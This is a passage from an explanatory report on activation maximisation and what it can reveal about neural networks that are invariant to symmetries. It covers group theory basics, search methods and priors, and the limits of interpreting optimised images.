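# Activation maximisation and what it can show about invariant neural networks

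## What is an invariant network, and what is an orbit?

Activation maximisation is a way of studying a trained neural network by searching for an input, such as an image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible, and treating that input as a sign of what the network has learned. An invariant network is one whose output stays the same when its input is transformed in certain ways, such as flipping a photograph left to right. Many networks are invariant to some transformations, by design or through training. This limits what the search can find, because the search relies on the network's responses, and a network that is invariant to flips responds identically to a picture and its mirror image. Stating the limit exactly requires a few terms from the mathematics of symmetry.

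In this report, a neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The parameters θ are another list of numbers, mostly the strengths of the connections inside the network. Training uses many examples to adjust θ and improve the outputs. After training, θ stays fixed and only x varies.

The function f depends on both x and θ, so it has two gradients, which are easy to confuse. The input gradient lists how fast the output changes as each entry of x changes with θ fixed, and the parameter gradient lists how fast it changes as each entry of θ changes with x fixed. For the tiny network f(x; θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the input gradient is (θ₁, θ₂) and the parameter gradient is (x₁, x₂). In larger networks the two also differ in length. In *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues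 (2024) worked with networks that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and took 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The input gradient of such a network has 784 entries, and its parameter gradient has about 1.8 million.

### Groups and orbits

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves an object, or some property of it, unchanged. Performing one symmetry after another gives a third symmetry, and undoing a symmetry gives one too. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group, and it always includes the identity, the transformation that does nothing. The smallest groups beyond the identity alone have two members, such as the identity and the left-right flip. Adding the up-down flip to this group means adding the half-turn as well, because the two flips together produce a half-turn, and the group then has four members. A square has eight symmetries: rotations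 by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections across the vertical, the horizontal and the two diagonals.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group's transformations produce. Under the mirror flip, the orbit of a handwritten 3 is the 3 and its mirror image. Under the eight symmetries of the square, a letter F has an orbit of eight images. A capital A with perfectly matching halves has only four, because flipping it left to right leaves it unchanged.

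The transformations that leave an input unchanged make up its stabiliser. For the F, this is the identity alone; for the A, it is the identity and the left-right flip. The size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser always equals the size of the group. This is eight times one for the F, four times two for the A, and one times eight for a plus sign in the middle of the image. Every transformation in the group leaves the plus sign unchanged, which makes it a symmetric input.

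The orbit average is the pixel-by-pixel mean of all the members of an orbit. For the handwritten 3, it is a half-bright 3 laid over its mirror image, which looks something like a faint 8. The average is always a symmetric input, because a transformation only reorders the members of the orbit and so doesn't change their sum. It is usually not a member of the orbit.

A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group, where g·x means x after the transformation. It therefore takes a single value on each orbit, the set of all g·x for a given x. A function F is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way, so that F(g·x) = g·F(x). *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the centre point of a handwritten digit, which moves with the digit. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*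 (Cohen and Welling, 2016) points out that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged.

Whether invariance is useful depends on the task. King and colleagues note that a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A network that is invariant to half-turns gives both images the same output, so it cannot reliably tell 6s from 9s. The textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts tissue slides, which can be placed under a microscope either way up, with road signs, whose meaning could change if they were reflected.

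Throughout this report, the group is finite and each transformation multiplies the input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Elbaz and colleagues assume the same in their theoretical results. These conditions are mild for images. Flips and quarter-turns only rearrange pixels, so their matrices have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, which makes them orthogonal. The conditions do exclude rotations through arbitrary angles, because there are infinitely many, and changes of scale, because they alter lengths.

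### Two pixels and a swap

A two-pixel image, x = (x₁, x₂), illustrates all of these terms. The group consists of the identity and the swap, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₁). The swap is the mirror flip for an image one pixel high and two pixels wide. The orbit of (3, 1) is {(3, 1), (1, 3)}, and the orbit average is (2, 2). The swap leaves an input unchanged only when x₁ = x₂. When plotted, these unchanged inputs form the diagonal line, and the swap is a reflection across it.

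Averaging an image with its swapped copy keeps the overall brightness but removes the contrast between the pixels. For example, (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1). The swap leaves (2, 2) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so the second part cancels and the average is (2, 2). The image (5, −1) has the same average, even though its contrast is larger.

| Input | Orbit | Stabiliser | Orbit average | x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
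|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | identity | (2, 2) | 4 | 3 |
| (5, −1) | (5, −1), (−1, 5) | identity | (2, 2) | 4 | −5 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | identity, swap | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The sum and the product in the last two columns are both invariant functions, but only the product has a different value on each of the three orbits. The sum fails because it is linear, and *Geometric Deep Learning* proves in one line that a linear invariant function can depend only on the orbit average. If f is invariant, f(x) equals the average of f over the orbit of x, and if f is also linear, that average equals f applied to the orbit average. For example, a linear function of an image that is invariant to shifts could use only the image's average colour. Invariant networks therefore need nonlinear steps to use more than this average. With such steps, the output at an orbit average can differ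 from the output on the orbit, as 4 differs from 3 in the table.

### How a network becomes invariant

The most direct method is to average. Take any network f, run it on every transformed copy of the input, and output the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x),

where the sum runs over all transformations g in the group G, and |G| is their number. Mathematicians call the operation that turns f into f̄ the Reynolds operator. The result is exactly invariant, because putting h·x in place of x makes the sum run over the same terms in a different order. Suppose f is a single artificial neuron, f(x; θ) = max(0, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂), with θ = (2, −1). It gives 5 for (3, 1) and 0 for (1, 3). The averaged neuron gives 2.5 for both.

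Averaging can be applied to a network that has already been trained. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) averaged published networks that imitate physical simulations, and in many cases the predictions improved without retraining. If the data and the true answers both have the symmetry, averaging cannot increase the expected squared error. It did not help on a set of fluid simulations whose starting conditions broke the symmetry. Elbaz and colleagues instead made averaging part of the network from the start and trained the averaged version. Averaging requires one run of the network for each member of the group, which is little extra computation for eight symmetries.

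Yarotsky (2018) proves in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* that averaged networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as one likes. Averaging therefore does not restrict what a network can represent, beyond imposing the symmetry. Yarotsky contrasts averaging with an "intrinsic" approach, in which the model's structure guarantees the symmetry, using polynomials as an illustration. In the two-pixel case, averaging x₁²x₂ over the swap gives ½(x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂²). The intrinsic approach builds the same polynomial from the invariant quantities x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂, by taking half their product.

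Most image networks follow the intrinsic approach, using equivariant layers and then pooling. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image, so shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount, except near the edges. Pooling then takes the maximum or mean over all positions, which discards the position. Cohen and Welling extended the idea to rotations and reflections by applying each filter in every orientation as well as at every position. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes such a network for tissue slides. Its channels come in groups of four (one for each rotation) or eight (with reflections added), and its final layer pools over each group.

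The pooling comes late because, as Cohen and Welling observe, if early features were already invariant, later layers could not detect whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly.

For two pixels, an equivariant layer could compute h₁ = max(0, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂) and h₂ = max(0, θ₁x₂ + θ₂x₁). Swapping the pixels swaps h₁ and h₂, so their mean doesn't change. That mean is the averaged neuron from before, so the two constructions are the same for a single layer. They differ in a deeper network, because later equivariant layers can combine h₁ with h₂, while averaging keeps the transformed copies separate until the end.

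The items in a set or graph, such as the atoms of a molecule or the members of a social network, have no particular order, so the output should not depend on how they are numbered. Averaging over the group takes a lot of computation, since even ten items have 3,628,800 orderings. The usual alternative is to apply one function ψ to every item, add up the results, and apply another function φ to the total. The output is invariant because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. With a suitable ψ, the total preserves everything about the items except their order. For example, if ψ(x) = (x, x²), the input (3, 1) gives the totals 4 and 10, which show that the values were 3 and 1 but not which came first.

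The remaining method, data augmentation, changes the data rather than the architecture. It adds transformed copies of the training examples, with the same labels, so that the network can learn the invariance during training. It is easy to apply and has become common even where symmetric architectures exist. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2 in favour of augmentation, as Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* One motive is speed, because architectures with built-in 3D rotation symmetry can run 10 to 100 times slower, according to Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*.

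### Built-in and learned invariance

Averaging, equivariant layers with pooling, and summation give built-in invariance, which means f(g·x; θ) = f(x; θ) for every value of θ, including the random values before training. Augmentation gives learned invariance, which holds only at the values of θ that training reached, if at all. For example, the network θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is invariant to swapping x₁ and x₂ only when θ₁ = θ₂. Training on (3, 1) and (1, 3) with the same label brings θ₁ and θ₂ closer together, but if it stops at θ = (1, 0.98), the outputs are 3.98 and 3.94. The distinction matters most for the parameter gradient, which is the same at x and g·x when invariance is built in but may differ when it is learned.

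Learned invariance varies a good deal in how close it comes to exact invariance. Shen and colleagues measured what share of a network's error came from imperfect rotation symmetry (strictly, equivariance) in three molecular tasks. The share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, in models of very different sizes. It did not reach zero, and it did not always stay low. In a network that generates protein structures, it was still about 6% after a million steps at one of the noise levels the network has to handle.

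Results for image classifiers look less clear-cut. *SEIS* (2026), which proposes a score for how invariant a network's internal layers are, reports that augmentation raised the deepest layer's score from about 0.28 to about 0.41. The kind of transformation also matters. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on 3D shapes. It learned invariance to shifts and changes of size from a few transformed copies of each shape, but needed more copies for rotations. For general stretching and shearing, its invariance error stayed higher even after many copies. Despite the molecular results, model size may matter as well. Experiments in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) suggest that invariance is harder to learn from data when a network has more parameters.

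Augmentation can still produce exact symmetry, though not in any one network. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions on the architecture and the random starting parameters, the mean output over all possible training runs is exactly equivariant at every stage of training, even though most of the individual networks are not. In the two-pixel case, a run is as likely to start at θ = (2, −1) as at (−1, 2), so for any asymmetry in one trained network, there is an equally likely network with the opposite asymmetry.

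## How does activation maximisation find an input that drives a network?

The search described here looks for the input x that makes one chosen number in a trained network as large as possible. That number could be the response of a single artificial neuron, the combined response of many neurons, or the network's score for a class such as "golf ball". Whatever produces the number is the unit, and the number itself is the unit's activation, a(x). In its general form, the objective is

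x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)],

where argmaxₓ means "the x that makes the following expression largest". R(x) is a penalty, which is high for inputs the researcher wants to avoid, such as images full of noise. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They fixed the norm of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of using a penalty.

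### The search, step by step

The activation of a deep network is too complicated a function for anyone to solve for x* directly. The search improves an image little by little instead:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the image and compute the input gradient of a(x) − λR(x), which gives the effect of slightly brightening each pixel.
3. Change every pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient: x ← x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)], where the small number η is the step size.
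4. Enforce any constraint, for example by rescaling the image to a fixed norm.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image. Stop when the activation no longer rises much, or after a set number of steps.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that activation maximisation closely resembles training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the parameters fixed. They ran 1,000 steps for each image.

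Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the activation but a very different image might produce a higher one. Different random starts can therefore lead to different images. Erhan and colleagues listed three ways to deal with this: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all. They ran nine starts for each unit and kept the best result.

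### A neuron with an exact answer

A single linear neuron that takes a two-pixel image x as input has activation a(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If its weights are w = (2, −1), the input gradient is (2, −1) at every x. Each step of size η therefore adds η(2, −1) to the image and raises the activation by η‖w‖² = 5η. Without a bound on x, the activation keeps rising and has no maximum.

If the norm of x is fixed at ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·x ≤ ‖w‖‖x‖ = ρ‖w‖, with equality only when x points in the same direction as w. The best input is therefore the rescaled weight vector, x* = ρw/‖w‖. If ρ = √20, this is (4, −2), and the activation is 10. When a search with step size 1 starts at (1, 1) and rescales x after each step, the activation rises from 1 to 8.94, 9.52 and 9.79 in the first three steps, and then approaches 10.

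A penalty on the norm has a similar effect. The gradient of w·x − λ‖x‖² is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ). With λ = ¼, the answer is again (4, −2).

Well before 2009, researchers were displaying the weights of first-layer neurons in image networks as pictures, often called filters. Erhan and colleagues observed that activation maximisation gives the same pictures for these neurons, up to scale. Unlike displaying the weights, it also gives pictures for neurons in deeper layers, which have no weights attached directly to the pixels.

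A nonlinear neuron can prevent the search from starting. Suppose the neuron above outputs max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) the total 2x₁ − x₂ is −1, so the output is 0 and stays 0 after any small change to the image, which means the gradient is zero. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem for the neuron itself by maximising the total that enters the nonlinearity.

### Where the method came from

Zhu and Cangelosi trace the idea of activation maximisation to the experiments of Hubel and Wiesel, who in 1959 found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call the stimulus a neuron responds to most its preferred stimulus. The gradient of an artificial neuron's activation is easy to compute, but nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's firing rate, so neuroscientists have to look for the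 preferred stimulus by presenting one stimulus after another.

Erhan and colleagues made the same comparison with neuroscience. Their networks learned without labels from 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits and 100,000 patches, each 12 by 12 pixels, of natural photographs. In the third layer, some of the optimised images looked like rough digits, and others showed corners. Each image activated few units other than the one it was made for. The researchers were surprised that most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same image, even though a third-layer activation could in principle have many separate peaks. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer led to the same image, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked so well before because the data were simple.

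*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits them with posing the problem and states it for any neuron in any layer of a classifier. Researchers soon extended the method from hidden neurons to whole classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) mentions that Le and colleagues used it to visualise classes in a network trained without labels. As networks and images grew, the results became harder to recognise, and making them recognisable became the main research problem. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, combined several new penalties and filters to do this.

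### What to maximise

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual targets for a convolutional network. One is a channel, the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions.

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | the response of one filter at one position |
| Channel | the responses of one filter, summed over all positions |
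| Layer | the squares of all responses in the layer, summed |
| Class logit | the score for a class before the softmax |
| Class probability | the output for a class after the softmax |

The choice of target affects what the image looks like. A single neuron depends on only part of the image, so the gradient is zero for all the other pixels and they don't change. A channel responds to its pattern anywhere, and each extra copy raises the sum, which is one reason so many of these images are filled with repeats. Summing over positions is also a form of pooling, so the total hardly depends on where the pattern is. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, uses the layer target to exaggerate whatever patterns a layer already detects in a picture.

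To find an input that drives a class output, the search can maximise either the class's logit or its probability. A logit zₖ is the network's raw score for class k, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose the logits for cat, dog and car are 2, 1 and 0, which makes the probability of cat 67%. Raising the cat logit to 4 increases the probability to 94%. Lowering the other two logits to −1 and −2 has the same effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing dog and car features from the input, without adding any cat features.

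Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising logits rather than softmax probabilities. They mention the explanation above and another possibility, that the softmax simply makes the optimisation harder. Zhu and Cangelosi also chose logits, for the first reason.

The search can also target a combination of neurons. If h(x) is the list of activations in a layer, the search can maximise v·h(x) for any direction v, and a single neuron is the special case in which v has one nonzero entry. Olah and colleagues maximised the sum of a neuron for black-and-white images and one for mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often gave interpretable images, though less often than single neurons did. But single neurons are not always a natural choice, since one that they examined responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars.

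### Why an unconstrained search returns noise

An unrestricted search on a modern image network usually produces something like television static, to which the unit responds very strongly. This is partly because images have so many entries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If the entries of the input gradient have an average size of 0.01, changing every image entry by 0.01 in the direction its gradient indicates raises the activation by about 15. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, such a change is barely visible. Many tiny, unrelated changes can therefore raise the activation more than a recognisable object can.

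The architecture also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional and pooling layers skip positions to save computation, so some pixels influence more of the later neurons than their neighbours do. Olah and colleagues showed that each of these layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the size of the gradient, and repeated steps then add the pattern to the image. They also linked the noise to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. Zhu and Cangelosi used activation maximisation to generate such examples.

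Noise of this kind is mostly high-frequency: brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Most of the variation in photographs is low-frequency, meaning brightness changes gradually, except at edges and in fine textures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference for a vision transformer, an image network that splits a picture into patches. The researchers used the best-known method of 2017 to make images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These images had far more high-frequency content than the photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, which explains how a method could work well in 2017 and fail a few years later.

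The network does respond to the static, but researchers usually want to know what the unit detects in realistic images. To find out, they add a prior, which is any assumption about what inputs look like.

### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The first priors were simple penalties that are now mostly of historical interest. The norm penalty, R(x) = ‖x‖², shrinks every pixel a little at each step, so pixels that do nothing for the activation fade. It does not distinguish noise from shapes. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same norm as one with the values 0, 0, 1, 1.

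Total variation does distinguish them. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, over all pairs of neighbours i and j.

The first row has a total variation of 3 and the second has 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas with few boundaries. It also discourages real edges and textures.

Blurring the image after each step works similarly. It weakens fine detail more than coarse detail, and Olah and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a penalty that grows with frequency. Some researchers replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges.

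Random transformations rely on a different principle. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, so that the search maximises an average,

x* = argmaxₓ E_τ[a(τ(x))],

where τ is a random transformation and E_τ is the average over all of them. Consider a fine checkerboard. If it moves by one pixel, every light square lands where a dark one was, so a gain at one position tends to become a loss at the next. A large shape hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, and its contribution survives the averaging. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

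This is similar to the averaging that makes a network invariant, but it happens in the search rather than in the network. The objective therefore depends less on small shifts and rotations, even if the network itself is sensitive to them.

### Searching in Fourier space

The Fourier transform F describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Olah and colleagues let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. They wrote the image as

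x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z contains the adjustable numbers, F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and w multiplies each wave by a fixed weight that is larger for low frequencies. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Every image that the pixels can form is still available, and the activation has the same maxima as before, but the search takes a different path. The weight is applied twice, once when the gradient passes back from x to z and once when the new z becomes an image, so a gradient step changes each wave in proportion to the square of its weight. If the weight is one over the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundred times as slowly. Broad shapes therefore form first, and they influence what the search adds later.

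Mathematicians call such a change of variables preconditioning. It may not count as a prior, because it does not change the objective. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local maxima. When they turned off all other remedies, it seemed to reduce the noise.

This, combined with random transformations, became the standard method. Fel and colleagues measured the high-frequency content it produces, and they report that it fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations it includes.

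### Image generators

In a stricter approach, also from before 2025, the search can use only images that a second network produces. A generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The search then looks for

z* = argmax_z a(G(z)),

and displays G(z*). Static is no longer a problem, because a good generator never produces it.

Using a generator produces the most realistic images, but makes it hard to tell where their content comes from. Suppose the optimised image for "golf ball" shows a ball on a lawn. The unit may respond to grass, or the generator may have added the lawn because golf balls in its training photographs usually lie on one. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two contributions, so they looked for a method without a generator.

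### Fixing the magnitudes

Their method, MACO, keeps the Fourier description but lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r ⊙ exp(iφ))))].

Here φ contains the phases and r the magnitudes, which stay fixed at their average over a set of natural photographs. Because the search cannot change the strength of each wave, it cannot add high-frequency noise beyond this average. It can only move the waves until their crests line up into edges and shapes. Experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from the phases motivated this choice. MACO adjusts half as many numbers as the earlier Fourier method. It also needs only two random transformations, cropping the image to about a quarter of its size on average and adding a little noise.

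Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers would recognise images made for one network. VGG16 named the intended class for 90% of the images made for ResNetV2 with MACO, and for 20% of those made with the earlier Fourier method.

Fel and colleagues also removed parts of MACO one after another. The average logit was 5.1 with the complete method and rose to 11.7 without the transparency mask (which hides unimportant areas), the cropping and the noise, but the images moved further from real photographs on both measures of realism. A prior therefore makes the images more realistic but reduces activation. It may also hide some of the features a network uses, including spurious ones. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to show these features.

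### Matching activations instead of maximising them

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further by replacing maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images. The reference images are random photographs of the class when the target is a class, and the photograph patches that activate the neuron most when the target is a hidden neuron.

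To compare two distributions, the method sorts the activations of each channel by size. If s₁ ≤ … ≤ sₙ are the sorted values for the new image and r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₙ are those for the references, averaged over the set, the loss to be minimised is

L = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)²,

summed over channels and layers. Suppose a channel has four positions, with the values 0, 0, 1 and 6 in the references. An image that repeats the channel's pattern everywhere might have the values 6, 6, 6, 6. For ordinary activation maximisation this is an excellent result, but here the loss is (36 + 36 + 25 + 0)/4 = 24.25. An image with the values 6, 0, 1, 0 has a loss of zero. Sorting discards the positions, so the loss penalises repetition without fixing where anything should be. Görgün and colleagues report that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult for their method, as for all the others they tried.

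Matching distributions alone would also reproduce irrelevant background. Many reference images for a neuron that detects birds' beaks will contain grass, which activates the channels for grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron, which gives grass little weight.

CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, recognised the intended class in 67% of the images VITAL produced for ResNet50, a 50-layer network, compared with 13% of MACO's images and 69% of real photographs. This comparison is more informative than the paper's measures of closeness to real images inside a network, because VITAL optimises something close to those measures. But the reference photographs also affect the result. VITAL begins with photographs of golf balls when it draws the class "golf ball", so a recognisable golf ball is weaker evidence about the network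 than one from a search that began with noise and used no photographs.

### Sampling instead of maximising

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the earlier penalties all act as assumptions about which images are probable. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). A penalty is thus equivalent to assuming, before considering the network, that an image x has a probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Penalising total variation, for instance, amounts to assuming that images are mostly flat patches.

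They replace this crude assumption with p(x), the distribution of natural images, and they draw samples where earlier methods took a maximum. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

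where β grows with the chosen level and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, for example, that there are only three kinds of image, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and activations of 0, 2 and 4. Activation maximisation always returns the third kind. With β = 1, the third kind makes up 26% of the samples instead of 1%, and the first kind makes up 43%. As β increases, the samples concentrate on the third kind, and in the limit the method becomes maximisation.

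The program EnergyDPS draws the samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates what the finished picture will look like. EnergyDPS computes the unit's activation for this estimate and uses the gradient to change the half-finished picture slightly so that the activation increases. The diffusion model keeps the picture natural.

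Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared the methods on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a large vision model, at similar levels of activation. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. Since diffusion models are built to produce good-looking pictures, a higher score does not show that the pictures are more faithful to the network. The old objection to generators also applies here, and the researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural. EnergyDPS is also slower than MACO and needs more memory.

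### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have changed the targets as well as the priors. Neurons that respond to cats, foxes and cars are hard to interpret, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to find units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite the activations h(x) of a layer as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Each feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the layer, so the search works as before, with the gradient passing through the autoencoder and then through the network. The DINOv3 features in the EnergyDPS experiments came from a variant of this technique.

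In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier and optimised an image to maximise the feature most strongly associated with golf balls. The image began as noise, then showed round shapes and finally objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik used such images to check what a feature represents before editing the classifier's weights. Editing the weights to suppress the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This result is independent evidence that the features matter to the classifier, which an optimised image alone cannot provide.

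In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and of patients with inherited Parkinson's disease. They then optimised images to activate features in the network. For some features, these images showed mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the cell nucleus, a structure that biologists can recognise.

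### Models of the brain

Activation maximisation has also returned to neuroscience. Researchers can't compute the gradient of a living neuron, but they can compute the gradient of a model of it. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used such models to make images that drove neurons in a visual area of the macaque brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) applied the idea to human brain scans.

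In one study, researchers showed video frames to a trained image classifier and collected about 78,000 activations per frame from its layers. They then used linear regression to predict, from these activations, how strongly each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) had responded when people watched the same video in a scanner. The regression weights act as one more layer on top of the network, so a voxel's predicted response can be maximised like the activation of any other unit. The search used 2,500 steps, with random transformations and the 2017 Fourier description.

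For voxels in an early visual area, the images had patches of strong contrast in the part of the visual field those voxels were known to respond to. For voxels in face-selective areas, they contained eyes and mouths. The researchers then made images for five entire brain regions and showed them to two people in the scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and one in the other. In a further test, the researchers showed four people images based on the scans of four others, and three of the five regions responded significantly more to their own images. The samples are small, but the test is unusually direct because it checks the images against the system the model is supposed to describe.

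### Text

Shinkle and Lescroart suggest text as another kind of stimulus, but the algorithm does not work on text without changes. A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. We can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it usually produces an embedding that does not match any token.

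One solution is to use the gradient only as a guide to which tokens to try. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the change in activation is approximately

a(new) − a(old) ≈ ∇ₑa · (e′ − e).

Suppose embeddings have two entries, the current token is at (1, 1) and the gradient there is (2, −1). A token at (2, 1) has an estimated gain of 2, one at (1, 0) a gain of 1, and one at (0, 3) a loss of 4. The program computes these estimates for the whole vocabulary, runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best. Running the model is necessary because the estimates are accurate only for small changes, and tokens can be far apart. Priors are useful here too, since the highest activation may come from a meaningless string of tokens. A penalty on text that a language model assigns a low probability serves the same purpose as total variation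 does for images.

Discrete inputs do make the result of the search easier to interpret. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that internal units are harder to connect to human concepts in vision models than in language models, partly because images don't come already divided into pieces like tokens.

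## How far can the optimised inputs be trusted?

Activation maximisation produces an image and measures how strongly the unit responds to it. Anyone with a copy of the network can confirm that response by running the image through it once. But researchers usually want to know what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs, and an optimised image is only indirect evidence of that. The problems discussed in this section can affect any network, and invariance to a symmetry adds a further limit.

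### What a maximum leaves out

An optimised image activates a unit strongly, but other images that also do so may look nothing like it. Suppose a unit's activation is a(x) = max(b(x), 0.7d(x)), where b(x) measures from 0 to 1 how much the image looks like a burrito, and d(x) how much it looks like a dog's body. A successful search returns an image of a burrito, with an activation of 1. A photograph of a dog can reach 0.7, which may be far more than most photographs reach, but the optimised image contains no trace of a dog. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that the method can miss features that produce, for example, 70% of the maximal activation.

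Görgün and colleagues show a channel in ResNet50 that responds to both burritos and dogs. Another responds to mattresses and racing cars, and a third to submarines, lotion and bulbuls, which are songbirds. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If the burrito and dog responses add up, so that a(x) = b(x) + d(x), the image that activates the channel most combines a burrito with a dog and may be hard to recognise as either. Görgün and colleagues used VITAL, their method based on reference photographs, to make a separate image for each thing a channel responds to. Another common remedy is to optimise several images together and penalise similarity between them.

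An optimised image may also activate units other than its target. Erhan and colleagues saw little of this in their small networks, but Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, note that an input that activates one feature usually activates many others more weakly. In their example, an image of stripes activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. The cross detector would respond more strongly to crosses, so they argue that the stripes should represent only the stripe detector. The detectors' responses to the stripes alone would not reveal this difference.

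### Can people predict a unit's response?

If optimised images show what a unit detects, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels of Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants looked at nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These were either real photographs or images optimised with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more.

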